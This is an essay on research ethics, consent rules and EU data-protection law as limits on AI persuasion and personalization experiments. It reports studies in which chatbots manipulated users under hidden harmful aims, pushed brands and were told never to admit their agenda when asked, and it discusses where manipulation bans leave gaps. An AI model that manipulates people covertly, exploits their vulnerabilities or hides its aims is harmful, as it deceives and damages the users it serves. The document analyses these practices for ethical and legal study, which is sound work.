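# Research ethics and the limits of personalization in AI persuasion experiments

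## What personalization studies measure and why the results might be too low

Research on AI persuasion measures how much a message from an AI system, or a conversation with one, changes what people think or do. Most of it studies large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In a typical experiment, researchers recruit people online, ask their opinion of a policy, have them talk with a chatbot instructed to argue one side, and then ask their opinion again. Sometimes the researchers also give the chatbot facts about the participant. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, and the facts increased the persuasive effect by about half a point on a 100-point scale.

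The facts in such a study might be a participant's age and party, which the participant typed into a form ten minutes earlier. An assistant on the same person's phone may hold a year of private conversations about family quarrels, a diagnosis or an overdraft, and may show which arguments changed the person's mind and which only annoyed them. Consent rules, limits on deception, data-protection law and cautious review boards (the committees that must approve or exempt research on people) all make it difficult to test whether that assistant would also gain half a point if someone used it for political persuasion. The small measured gain may therefore underestimate what a system outside the laboratory could do, or it may be about right.

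### Persuasive effect and personalization effect

*Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), defines persuasion as any deliberate attempt to move someone's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a chosen direction. The persuasive effect is how far attitudes move towards the AI's position compared with a control group, usually in points on a 0–100 scale of agreement. Personalization means using information about a person to change what an AI says to them. The personalization effect is the system's persuasive effect with that information minus its effect without it.

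In an invented example, a control group ends the study with an average agreement of 50, people who talked to a generic AI end at 58, and people who talked to a personalized AI end at 59. The personalized AI has a persuasive effect of 9 points (59 minus 50), and the personalization effect is 1 point (59 minus 58).

We therefore can't infer anything about personalization from a large persuasive effect. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI moved opinions 4.1 points further than elite debaters who had trained against it. The lead disappeared when the researchers held the AI to human message lengths and writing speeds. The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could fit into a reply.

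The persuasive effect also depends on what the control group does. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave their control group one-sided information cards. The cards about health supplements were unusually convincing, which may be part of why the chatbot looked weakest on health. The personalization effect doesn't depend on the control group, because the control group's result cancels out when one persuasive effect is subtracted from the other: (59 − 50) − (58 − 50) = 59 − 58.

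However, a "generic" chatbot in a live conversation still reads and answers what the person writes, so the subtraction measures only how much the system's prior information about that person adds to what they reveal as they talk.

Personalization can help only if there is variation in response, meaning that different people respond to different messages. Hackenburg and colleagues also stress this condition. Suppose the AI in the example has two arguments. Argument A moves half the population by 10 points and the other half by 6, and argument B does the reverse. A generic AI that uses A on everyone moves people by 8 points on average, which gives the 58 in the example. If the AI uses a profile to pick the right argument three times in four, the average is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9 points, which gives the 59. With a perfect profile, the average would be 10 points.

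In symbols, if τ(i, m) is the number of points by which message m moves person i, the most that personalization can add is

E[max over m of τ(i, m)] − max over m of E[τ(i, m)],

where E is the average over people. The first term gives everyone their own best message, and the second gives everyone the message that is best on average. Here the answer is 10 − 8 = 2. If both arguments moved everybody equally it would be zero, and a year of private conversations would be worth no more than an age and a party.

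### Profile depth

Profile depth describes how much a system knows about a person and how intimate that knowledge is. We can divide it into six levels.

The lowest level of personalization uses only the person's stated attitude. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models each participant's starting score on the issue and a short written explanation of it. The next level adds demographics. For some of their models, the same researchers added nine items such as age, gender, ideology and party. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) used about this much personal information to study live debates against GPT-4, in what it calls a "controlled, harmless setting".

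Psychological traits make up the third rung. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people fill in a survey of psychological scales, life events, hobbies and personal circumstances, which took a median of 26 minutes. For one group, a language model turned the answers into a written portrait, so that a high score for "need for cognition" became "likes mental challenges". A chatbot then used the portrait while giving relationship advice over five days. (The study was about advice and disclosure. Nobody was trying to change a political opinion.)

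A second group in that study reached the fourth rung, message history. Their chatbot carried forward summaries of the previous days' conversations, which totaled at most eighty minutes by the last session. Akbulut and colleagues call their sources narrow and note that email archives, browsing history or calendars might have different effects.

Bodily signals are the fifth. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore virtual-reality headsets while a chatbot argued against opinions they had picked themselves. In half the conversations, the chatbot received readings of their heart rate and pupil size after each turn. Unlike a profile, these readings change during the argument.

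The highest level of personalization uses a person's known vulnerabilities, such as grief, debt, addiction, loneliness, or a fear that has swayed them before. The manipulation study by Akbulut and colleagues does not cover highly personalized techniques that exploit vulnerable people, which it leaves to future work.

The rungs are ordered by how intimate the data are. There is little evidence, even for the lower rungs, on whether more intimate data make messages more persuasive. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of persuasion and deception by language models, found hints that psychological data work better than demographic data, but the studies differed in too many other ways to support that conclusion.

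A system can also personalize more deeply without asking people about themselves. The GPT-4 debate study lists data that software can use to infer personal attributes, including Facebook likes, social media posts, phone sensors and card spending. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion*, which describes a framework by Teeny and Matz, adds conversations with chatbots as a possible new source. The five-day study used only what participants had stated and told its models not to speculate further.

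### When an underestimate is structural

An estimate can be too low by chance. Adding participants reduces that risk, which is small with nearly 77,000 people. But a larger sample cannot reveal the effect of a treatment that nobody received. If every study gives the chatbot nine survey answers, even a million participants will only yield a very precise estimate of how nine survey answers affect persuasion.

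Researchers often say that their own results are too low, usually because of a choice that the next team could make differently. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) calls its findings "likely a lower bound" because the researchers did not fine-tune their models, refine their prompts over several rounds or adapt the ads to feedback. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), an experiment with e-book shopping, the researchers picked the sponsored products at random, and they say that a real advertiser who matched products to customers could plausibly do better. Both remarks may well be right, but anyone with the time and money could run the stronger versions of these experiments.

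A structural underestimate is a result that is too low because of how studies must be designed. For example, the researchers in the manipulation study tested the chatbot with invented charities, investment funds and food supplements because they hold that inflicting real harm on participants is indefensible. A more determined team would face the same limit. The limit shows that the experiment differs from the real world, but to call the result an underestimate, one also has to show that it would be higher without the limit.

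### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

"Too low" needs an object, and there are at least three candidates.

One thing these studies measure is the effect of the treatment they tested. Across the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues ran, the average persuasive effect was 9.4 points. There is no particular reason to think this is too low as an estimate of how much those chatbots persuaded those participants in a few minutes of conversation.

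The same researchers also estimated the most that a system could achieve by combining the most persuasive choices of model, prompt, training and personalization, and arrived at 15.9 points. Little of that increase can come from personalization, because its measured effect was so small. The estimate is also a maximum only over the options they had. It doesn't cover a system with access to a person's message history, or one permitted to exploit a bereavement.

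Most persuasion experiments pay people to sit through a message, so they measure whether people accept it but not whether they would receive it in actual use. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) builds on an older idea from political science that a voter must receive a message before accepting it. In two experiments with about 10,400 people, Chen and colleagues found chatbots about as persuasive as campaign advertisements once people were exposed to them. Including the cost of getting people's attention, they estimated $48 to $74 per persuaded voter for chatbots and $100 for conventional campaigning, but judged the conventional methods much easier to scale up.

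Low reach greatly reduces an AI's effect on average opinion. If 5 in 100 voters talk to the invented AI, its 9-point effect moves average opinion in the electorate by 0.45 points. If 40% of that change lasts a month, which is roughly what Hackenburg and colleagues observed for one model, 0.18 points remain. Doubling the personalization effect from 1 point to 2 would raise the remaining change to 0.20 points.

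A laboratory result can badly understate how much a system could persuade one person while overstating its influence on a population. But it could also understate the influence on a population if the system is an assistant that people consult every day, because it already has their attention. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) also points out that real persuasion happens over many contacts and channels, which existing experiments do not capture.

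### The argument in five premises

For structural reasons, the personalization effect measured in studies may underestimate what an unconstrained AI product or campaign tool could achieve in real use.

1. The rules keep experiments shallow. For this to be true, ethics review, consent, limits on deception and data-protection law must be what holds researchers to the lower rungs. If they stay there because survey questions are cheap and quick, the shallowness is real but nothing forces it. A board that approved a study with intimate profiles and real political persuasion would count against the premise.

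2. Richer data would persuade more. This takes enough variation in response for better matching to pay. The richer data must also show who responds to what, which age and party do not, and the model must be able to turn that knowledge into better words. If any of these is missing, a deeper profile adds nothing.

3. Tailored manipulation would add to that. Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning, as opposed to giving reasons the person can inspect. In the example with arguments A and B, richer data help the AI choose between the two, while manipulation would add a C that no review board would allow. The premise holds only if C moves people further than honest argument does, and if it works better when it fits the individual. A trick that works equally well on everyone raises the persuasive effect and leaves the personalization effect where it was.

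4. Participants' knowledge that they are being studied or persuaded weakens the effect. It would have to weaken actual attitude change, and not only people's opinion of the persuader; Wei and colleagues measured the two separately for this reason. It would also have to hurt the personalized AI more than the generic one. If wariness takes 2 points off both, the scores fall from 58 and 59 to 56 and 57, and the personalization effect is still 1.

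5. Nothing else about real use cancels these gains. People would have to start such conversations and stay in them, which Hackenburg and colleagues consider an open question for demanding political discussion. The personal data would have to be accurate enough to help. Rival messages, distrust of the sender and the safeguards that AI companies build into their products would have to leave some of the gain standing.

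The conclusion does not always depend on all five premises. If the ethics rules constrain the experiments, and if richer data, manipulation or unawareness adds any persuasive effect, then the experiments understate how much a system could persuade a person who is already listening. Extending this conclusion to elections or markets also requires the fifth premise. The premises are consistent with a true personalization effect of 1 point or 10, so they don't establish the size of the error.

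## What consent, deception and review rules allow

If ethics rules are the reason persuasion experiments stay shallow, an experiment that uses intimate profiles and real political arguments should break at least one of them. The relevant rules in the United States are federal regulations, the principles behind them, and the codes of professional associations. Review committees in Europe and in companies work differently.

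### The Belmont principles

In 1974 the US government created a national commission to work out the ethics of research on people. In 1979 the commission issued the Belmont Report, which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) hosts online as *Read the Belmont Report*. The report rests on three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those who can't fully do so, and it is the basis for requiring informed consent. Beneficence means avoiding harm and weighing the remaining risks against the benefits. Justice means sharing the burdens of research fairly, which affects whom researchers may recruit.

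Consent is awkward for a persuasion study, because someone who knows exactly what a chatbot is trying to do may resist it. The commissioners accepted that researchers sometimes have to hold information back, on three conditions:

- the study truly needs the concealment;
- the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal;
- the researchers have an adequate plan for debriefing participants, when appropriate, and for sharing the results.

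Under the Belmont Report, researchers may never hide a risk to get people to cooperate, and they must answer direct questions about the research truthfully. The report also warns researchers not to confuse disclosure that would ruin a study with disclosure that would merely inconvenience them.

The justice principle matters most for the highest level of personalization, which uses a person's known vulnerabilities. The commissioners wanted to protect the very sick and the poor from researchers who pick them because they are easy to manipulate. A study of how well an AI can exploit grief or debt needs people who are grieving or in debt, so its designers would have to defend choosing people because they are vulnerable.

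The commissioners were thinking mainly of medicine. In a footnote, they declined to set policy on "social experimentation", whose problems they thought might be quite different, and left it to a later body.

### The Common Rule

The binding US regulations, known as the Common Rule and published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Protection of Human Subjects*, cover research that a federal agency conducts, funds or regulates. A review board has at least five members, including one whose main concerns are non-scientific and one with no other tie to the institution. The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it. University officials may stop a study that the board has approved, but they may not overrule a rejection.

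A study carries minimal risk if researchers expect it to cause no more harm or discomfort than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological tests. This standard is fairly lenient for persuasion research, because people already see campaign advertisements and argue with relatives, and many ask chatbots for advice. A short argument with a chatbot about the minimum wage seems no riskier. The standard may loosen as assistants that know a lot about their users become common, although a review board could object that common practices can still be harmful.

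Some studies are exempt from most of the regulations. The exemption that best fits persuasion experiments covers "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree in advance to take part. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive, and unlikely to have a significant adverse lasting impact. The researcher must also have no reason to think participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. The regulations give mild examples, such as playing an online game, solving puzzles under different noise conditions, and dividing a small sum of money with someone else.

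There is also a privacy condition, which a study meets if nobody can readily identify the participants from the records, if a leak of their answers would not harm them, or if a board carries out a limited review of the privacy safeguards.

An exempt study can include deception only if participants authorize it beforehand. The researchers must tell participants that they will be unaware of, or misled about, the nature or purposes of the research, but don't have to explain what the deception will be. A consent form could warn people that some information about the chatbot will be false or missing, without revealing that the chatbot is trying to sell them something.

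A study that misses the exemption goes to a board, which normally requires informed consent. The board may waive consent, or let researchers leave out some of the usual information, if:

- the research carries no more than minimal risk;
- the researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver or alteration;
- any identifiable private information has to be identifiable for the research to be practicable;
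- the waiver or alteration will not harm participants' rights and welfare;
- participants receive the relevant facts afterwards, where appropriate.

The regulations can allow experiments on people who don't know they are taking part. The hardest condition to meet is often that the research couldn't practicably be done without waiving consent, since an online survey company can supply thousands of people willing to consent.

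When a review board weighs the risks of a study, it should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy. A board that followed this rule would not reject an experiment on the grounds that a political campaign might copy the technique. It could still count the distress of a participant whose own messages the AI had used against them.

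### Professional codes

The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows psychologists to deceive participants only if the study's likely value justifies it and no effective honest method is feasible. Psychologists may not deceive people about research that is reasonably expected to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as is feasible, and no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data. For a persuasion study, the rule about severe distress is the most restrictive of these. However, the code applies to psychologists, and many people who run AI persuasion experiments are political scientists or computer scientists.

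The council of the American Political Science Association (APSA) adopted *Principles and Guidance for Human Subjects Research* (2020). The document covers a gap in the federal regulations, which protect the people in a study but offer little guidance on elections the study might disturb. Under the principles, researchers should generally not compromise the integrity of political processes without the consent of the people their research directly engages. In unclear cases, researchers should use their best judgement. APSA did not intend the principles to be used to obstruct research or punish anyone.

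How much the principles should demand was disputed. An earlier version, APSA's *Principles of Ethics for Human Subjects Research and Guidance*, held that a researcher's duties may go beyond what regulators require. EGAP (2020), a network that focuses on field experiments, replied that political scientists are also citizens with a stake in politics, and that the principles should respect this. Journals can press researchers to follow voluntary guidance. In Cambridge University Press' *Implementing New Norms for Research with Human Participants*, a journal's editors explain how they handle manuscripts in light of the new principles. A researcher who expects a journal to object to a design may drop it, even if a review board would have approved it.

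### Committees in Europe and in companies

Europe has no single equivalent of the Common Rule for social research. Swedish law requires approval for research that uses sensitive personal data, including political opinions, or that aims to affect people psychologically. The decision binds the researchers. Elsewhere, a social science ethics committee's authority may come only from university policy or a funder's conditions. The University of Zurich described its committee's assessment of a covert AI persuasion experiment on Reddit as a recommendation without legal force.

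Companies have more freedom in the United States. If a company pays for its own experiment and no federal agency regulates it, the Common Rule generally doesn't apply, although state law might. The company can set up an ethics committee, but it decides whether the committee can stop a project. Many companies choose to have their research reviewed, and their staff often work with university researchers who need approval. But a company could test whether chat histories make its assistant more persuasive without any review by an outside board.

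In practice, private funding doesn't exempt a university team from ethics review. Coefficient Giving, a private funder, paid for an experiment on political persuasion at Yale, and the researchers still submitted it to the university's ethics committee.

### What boards have let through

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two studies in which chatbots argued with a total of 19,145 people about a $15 federal minimum wage and about whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. In the second study, which used GPT-5 and three other leading models of late 2025, the chatbot always argued against the participant's stated view. Yale's Human Subjects Committee deemed the research exempt.

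In the first study, the chatbots raised the share of people who supported the tuition policy by about 20 percentage points over a control group, compared with 13.5 points for a short video of a human advocate. A study evidently doesn't require full review just because it involves a live political issue, an opponent that takes the other side and a large effect.

MIT's ethics committee also determined that a study in which a chatbot manipulated its users was exempt. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) had 150 people plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot. At ten points in the 28-turn script, the chatbot flattered the user, claimed human memories, favoured a brand, introduced an unrequested topic or gave mildly harmful advice. Participants who had no warning system followed 71.7% of its steered recommendations, and half of them chose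 a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings. The stakes were low, though, since even the harmful advice was like encouraging someone to eat richly on holiday or to put client names in a presentation.

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) went further in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, in which 1,035 people asked a chatbot for advice on everyday matters such as loneliness, careers and investing. Some versions of the chatbot had a harmful hidden aim, such as making the person more dependent on AI or more willing to make risky investments. Some also had a profile of the person's demographics, values and personality, based on a questionnaire. A review board approved the study, which the researchers treated as "authorized deception", and all participants were fully debriefed.

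An ethics board approved both personalization and manipulation in this experiment, which counts against the claim that ethics review keeps them out of the laboratory. To protect participants, though, the researchers avoided self-harm, illegal activity and severe coercion, and they say their data may underestimate manipulation where more is at stake. They also collected as little identifying information as they could.

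A follow-up study, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), tested whether on-screen warnings protect people from the version of this chatbot that had a harmful aim but no profile. Among the 250 people who saw no warnings, agreement with the chatbot's position rose by an average of 15.3 points on a 0–100 scale over the conversation.

The researchers debriefed participants in two stages. They first disclosed that they had instructed the chatbot to manipulate participants, and revealed its hidden aim. Participants then rated the advice again before the researchers explained the full purpose of the study. Among people who had seen no warnings, the average rating of the advice's accuracy fell from 4.91 to 3.93 on a seven-point scale, and their intention to follow at least some of it fell from 4.24 to 3.63.

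The debriefing partly worked, but many people still seemed inclined to use advice they now knew was manipulative. The researchers did not measure the original belief again afterward, so we can't tell how much of the 15-point change the debriefing undid. This matters because a board that allows deception relies partly on debriefing to repair the damage.

The same experiment also raises a problem with Belmont's requirement of truthful answers to questions about the research. In 22 of their 1,927 messages, participants in the group that saw warnings asked the chatbot whether it was manipulating them. The researchers had instructed it never to reveal that it had an agenda. The commissioners who wrote the Belmont Report in 1979 did not have to consider whether a question to a chatbot counts as a question about the research.

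### Four kinds of limit

There are at least four possible reasons why an experiment leaves something out, so a shallow profile does not by itself show that ethics rules limited the study.

| Kind of limit | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Hiding a serious risk so that people agree to take part | Nothing, within research |
| Allowed only with a waiver | Persuading people who don't know they are in a study | A board's decision that the conditions for a waiver hold |
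| Allowed but avoided out of caution | Using messages that volunteers knowingly hand over to argue about a painful topic | A more willing research team or board |
| Not attempted for cost or convenience | Asking nine survey questions instead of collecting a year of messages | Time and money |

Only the first three are ethical constraints. Caution is the least stable of them because it depends on who is on the team and on the board, so an underestimate caused by caution could disappear without any change in the rules.

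It is often hard to tell whether researchers limited a study for ethical reasons or for convenience. A study that was never proposed leaves no record of a refusal, and boards don't usually publish the proposals they reject. The best evidence is often the researchers' own explanation. Shen and colleagues say they avoided high stakes because of the risk to participants, so that limit was set for ethical reasons. Smith and colleagues left profiles out of their follow-up for a different reason. They wanted to test warnings, and a board had already approved a personalized version of nearly the same chatbot.

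Cost can explain a great deal here. In the study by Shen and colleagues, changes in belief had a standard deviation of about 22 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a personalization effect of d points at the usual 5% significance level, a simple two-group experiment with that much variation needs roughly

n = 15.7 × (22 / d)²

people in each group. For an effect of 1 point, this is about 7,600 people per group. Recruiting 15,200 people to answer nine questions is expensive but doable. Recruiting 15,200 people who will upload their private messages is a different matter, even if every review board in the country approves. For an effect of 5 points, about 300 people per group would be enough. A modest study with intimate data could therefore detect a large gain from personalization, but it would probably miss a small one.

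### An AI that reads private messages

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers at an American university recruit 600 adults and ask each to upload a year of private messages. According to the consent form, the messages are for a study of writing style. In fact, an AI spends twenty minutes arguing against each volunteer's view on abortion. It reads the messages of only half the volunteers beforehand and uses whatever it finds in its arguments to them. All the volunteers rate their agreement with a statement about abortion before and after.

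This study would not qualify for the exemption. The exemption covers information that people provide through their answers or through recordings, which doesn't include an archive of old messages. The volunteers also haven't agreed to be misled. And the researchers have good reason to expect offence or embarrassment, because the AI could build its argument around a message about a miscarriage, for example.

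Failing the exemption only sends the study to a board. The board would normally require informed consent, and these volunteers have consented to something else. It could let the researchers leave the true use of the messages out of the consent form, but only if the risk is minimal. An unexpected argument about one's own miscarriage is very hard to describe that way. The study also fails the Belmont condition that undisclosed risks be no more than minimal. **The secret use of intimate messages is what stops the study.**

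The messages create another problem because other people wrote many of them. Under the Common Rule, a person can become a research subject when a researcher obtains identifiable private information about them, and the volunteers' friends never agreed to that. The board could consider waiving the consent requirement for them, but it would probably ask why software can't delete the friends' side of the conversation.

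Neither the subject of abortion nor the attempt to change someone's mind rules out the study. The Common Rule does not ban political topics, and the Yale experiment also had a chatbot argue against people's own views. Abortion does make the messages more likely to contain something painful.

The researchers could change the design as follows:

- Before anyone uploads anything, they explain that an AI will read the messages and may use them to try to change the volunteer's mind about abortion. Volunteers also agree that the researchers will hold some details back until the end.
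- Software on the volunteer's own device removes other people's words, and volunteers can delete anything else.
- The AI may use what the messages reveal about a person's values and ways of reasoning, but not illness, bereavement or pregnancy loss. The researchers exclude people for whom the topic is likely to be traumatic.
- Volunteers can leave at any time without losing their payment. After a debriefing, they rate their agreement again, and the researchers check on them a month later.

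The new version would probably still need board review, and data-protection law might add conditions, but a board could reasonably approve it. The AI would have a far more detailed profile than age and party, and it could still argue seriously against the volunteer's real political opinion. However, it couldn't use the miscarriage, and the volunteer would know it had read their messages. The experiment could therefore test whether richer data make honest arguments more persuasive, but not what happens when an AI exploits a person's grief or reads their messages without their knowledge.

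### How far consent can take researchers

One reply to the first premise, which the revised protocol supports, is that researchers can study deep profiles whenever they like if people may volunteer their intimate data. This reply has considerable merit, because respect for persons includes respecting an adult's decision to take part in something unpleasant. The Belmont commissioners even accepted that, in rare cases, a participant's clear willingness could help justify a significant risk. Other experiments described earlier have already used long psychological surveys, summaries of several days of conversation and heart rate readings, all from willing participants.

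However, volunteers for such a study may be unusual. Smith and colleagues asked participants to rate how personal their disclosures to AI systems had been, and only 52 of the 488 chose the top of the five-point scale. A study that needs intimate chat histories would have to draw heavily on people like these, who may trust AI more than others do or have less to hide. Its result could be too high or too low for everyone else.

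Consent also changes the experiment, because someone who has just agreed to let an AI read their messages and argue with them knows more about what the AI will do than the user of an ordinary assistant does. Researchers can withhold some details, but they can't get informed consent to use intimate messages while hiding that the AI will use them.

Consent does not remove the limits on harm. A person who agrees to be misled about a study's purpose has not agreed to let an AI exploit their addiction or fear of being alone. Even if researchers disclose this in advance, the review board must still decide whether the knowledge is worth the risk and require additional safeguards for people who are likely to be vulnerable to undue influence.

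The first premise is therefore much weaker for profile depth than for secrecy or exploitation. US research rules don't limit an experiment to nine survey questions. Few studies use richer profiles, but that could be due as much to the cost of recruiting 15,200 willing people as to the caution of review boards.

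## What data-protection law says about political profiles

European researchers must follow data-protection law even after a review board has approved their study and volunteers have agreed to take part. Companies and political parties that might deploy a persuasive AI must also follow it. The law can make experiments underestimate what these deployers could achieve only if it restricts researchers more tightly than it restricts deployers.

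### Political opinions under the GDPR

The main law is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), known as the GDPR. It applies to organisations based in the EU and to those elsewhere that offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there, such as an American chatbot company with users in France.

Article 4(4) of the GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their health, finances, interests or behaviour. A language model that turns survey answers into a written portrait of a participant is profiling that person. The organisation needs one of six legal grounds to do this, such as the person's consent, a contract with them, or a legitimate interest that their rights do not override.

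Article 9 sets stricter rules for special-category data, which organisations may not collect, store or use unless one of ten exceptions applies. This category includes data that reveal political opinions, religious beliefs, ethnic origin or trade union membership, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation.

The special categories of data don't match the six levels of profile depth. A person's stated attitude to a policy is the shallowest kind of profile, but it is special-category data if it reveals a political opinion. An overdraft or a mother's recent death is far more intimate, yet neither is a special category. A team that asks participants one question about immigration therefore needs an Article 9 exception just as much as a team that asks for their diaries, so the law gives researchers little reason to keep profiles shallow.

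Data can also fall into a special category because of what someone could infer from them. In case C-184/20 (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a Lithuanian law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published much of each declaration online, including the names of spouses and partners, from which readers could deduce a person's sexual orientation. The court held that publishing such data counts as processing special-category data, even though a partner's name is not sensitive in itself.

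The Lithuanian court had also asked about political opinions, but the final ruling mentions only sexual orientation. The judges' reasoning covers sensitive information in general, however, so it very probably extends to political opinions.

They didn't specify how reliable the deduction has to be. A newspaper subscription is decent evidence of someone's politics, and a postcode is weaker. If weak evidence is enough, most useful political profiles are special-category data, because a fact that helps an AI choose a political argument for someone is often a clue to how they vote.

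### Consent and research

Explicit consent is the simplest exception for a persuasion experiment. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific and informed. People can withdraw it at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as agreeing.

Another exception covers scientific research without requiring consent, but it needs a basis in EU or national law, so researchers' options may vary by country. As safeguards, Article 89 requires researchers to use no more data than they need, and to use data that don't identify anyone if the study can be done that way.

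In return, researchers get some freedoms that most other users of data lack:

- They can reuse data that someone collected for a different purpose.
- They can keep data for longer.
- They can refuse to erase data if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it.
- National law can exempt them from some duties, such as giving people access to their data.

What researchers must tell people about the use of their data depends on where the data come from. Researchers who get data from a third party need not inform the person if doing so would seriously impair the study, but they must protect the person's interests in other ways. No such exemption exists for data that participants provide themselves, so researchers must state the purpose when they collect them. The sham study of writing style in the earlier hypothetical would therefore be a legal problem in Europe as well as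 an ethical one, unless a national exemption for academic work applied.

The EU may soon loosen some of these rules. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed a negotiating position on amendments to the GDPR. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the amendments would define "scientific research" more clearly and give research organisations some targeted exemptions. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that they would also allow some use of sensitive data in developing and operating AI systems, with safeguards. That could help AI companies at least as much as universities. The amendments are not yet law, and the Council cannot start negotiating with the European Parliament until the Parliament agrees its own position.

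### Stricter rules for political advertisers

Political advertisers must also follow the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Most of it has applied since 10 October 2025, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2024). It covers messages from parties and candidates, as well as campaign messages from others that are designed to influence an election, a referendum or legislation. It doesn't cover opinions that people express in a personal capacity.

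Under Article 18, an advertiser may use personal data to target online political advertising only if:

- the organisation responsible for the data collected them from the person directly;
- the person has given explicit consent to this use, separately from any other;
- the targeting involves no profiling with special-category data.

EU law gives researchers more freedom to personalize political arguments than it gives campaigns. A university can use a volunteer's political opinions to choose arguments for her if she consents, but a party can't use them to profile her for online advertising even with her consent. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some of their chatbots each participant's party and ideology, which an EU campaign could not lawfully use to target an online advertisement.

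A party can still send newsletters to its members and subscribers without meeting these conditions, as long as it doesn't use personal data to choose who gets which message.

Campaigns that do target people must also tell them so. Each advertisement must come with an explanation of which groups the advertiser targeted, what kinds of personal data it used, and whether AI was involved. According to the fourth premise, people are easier to persuade when they don't know what is happening, so a campaign that obeys the regulation gives up much of that advantage.

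The scope of the profiling ban is still unclear. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, held an online meeting in March 2026 while drafting guidance. Its *Report on stakeholder event on processing of personal data* (2026) records that participants struggled to tell permitted personalization from prohibited profiling. Several speakers noted that political targeting increasingly relies on values and personality traits inferred from writing style or consumption habits. Participants also reported that many platforms and publishers had cut back on political advertising or dropped it.

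How the regulation applies to chatbots is even less clear. It defines targeting as addressing an advertisement only to a specific person or group, or excluding them. A party's chatbot that anyone can open doesn't select its audience, but each of its replies goes to one person. Article 18 has no exemption for research, so a university team that tested tailored messages during a real referendum campaign would also have to ask whether those messages were advertising.

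The UK left the EU before the regulation existed. Its version of the GDPR keeps the ban on processing data that reveal political opinions, with an exception for explicit consent (*Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data*). *Special category data*, guidance from the UK regulator, the ICO, advises that campaigners usually need explicit consent before they use such data, including inferred data, to target political messages. But registered political parties have a qualified exception for data about political opinions, so a British party may have legal options that a French one lacks.

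### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act also restricts what an AI may do with a profile. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

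A related ban covers AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific socio-economic situation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Both bans have been in force since February 2025, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. An amendment of July 2026 left them in place and added two prohibitions to the Act, as the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part I*.

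These bans do not clearly cover political manipulation. Persuasion experiments mostly measure changes in attitude, whereas the ban on manipulation requires a changed decision and significant harm. CMS gives physical, psychological, financial and economic harm as examples, and it is debatable whether a voter suffers any of these by voting differently. The list of vulnerabilities leaves out grief and loneliness, though debt would probably count as a socio-economic situation. An AI that used a voter's bereavement to win their vote might therefore fall outside both bans, but the GDPR's general requirement to treat people fairly would still apply.

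The Act is even more permissive for researchers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, shows that the Act does not apply to AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A university that built a manipulative chatbot only for an experiment would fall outside the ban. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a commercial model with a few added instructions, which is what many experiments use. The Act also exempts companies' research on products they haven't released, but it covers any testing in real-world conditions.

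If a European university never tests whether an AI can exploit grief, ethics review is a more likely reason than the AI Act.

### One chat history in three hands

Suppose Claire, who lives in Lyon, has talked to an AI assistant for a year. She has asked it about her rent arrears and a thyroid condition, and it has helped her write angry messages to her brother about his views on immigration. She has never mentioned how she votes. The table shows roughly what EU law would let three organisations do with her chat history.

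| | University | Assistant's provider | Political campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the history | Yes, if Claire agrees to hand it over | Already has it | Only from Claire herself, if it wants to target advertising |
| Infer her politics from it | Yes, with explicit consent or under the research exception | Usually only with explicit consent | Not to target online advertising |
| Use her politics to choose arguments for her | Yes, with explicit consent | With explicit consent, unless it is political advertising | Not in online advertising, even with consent |

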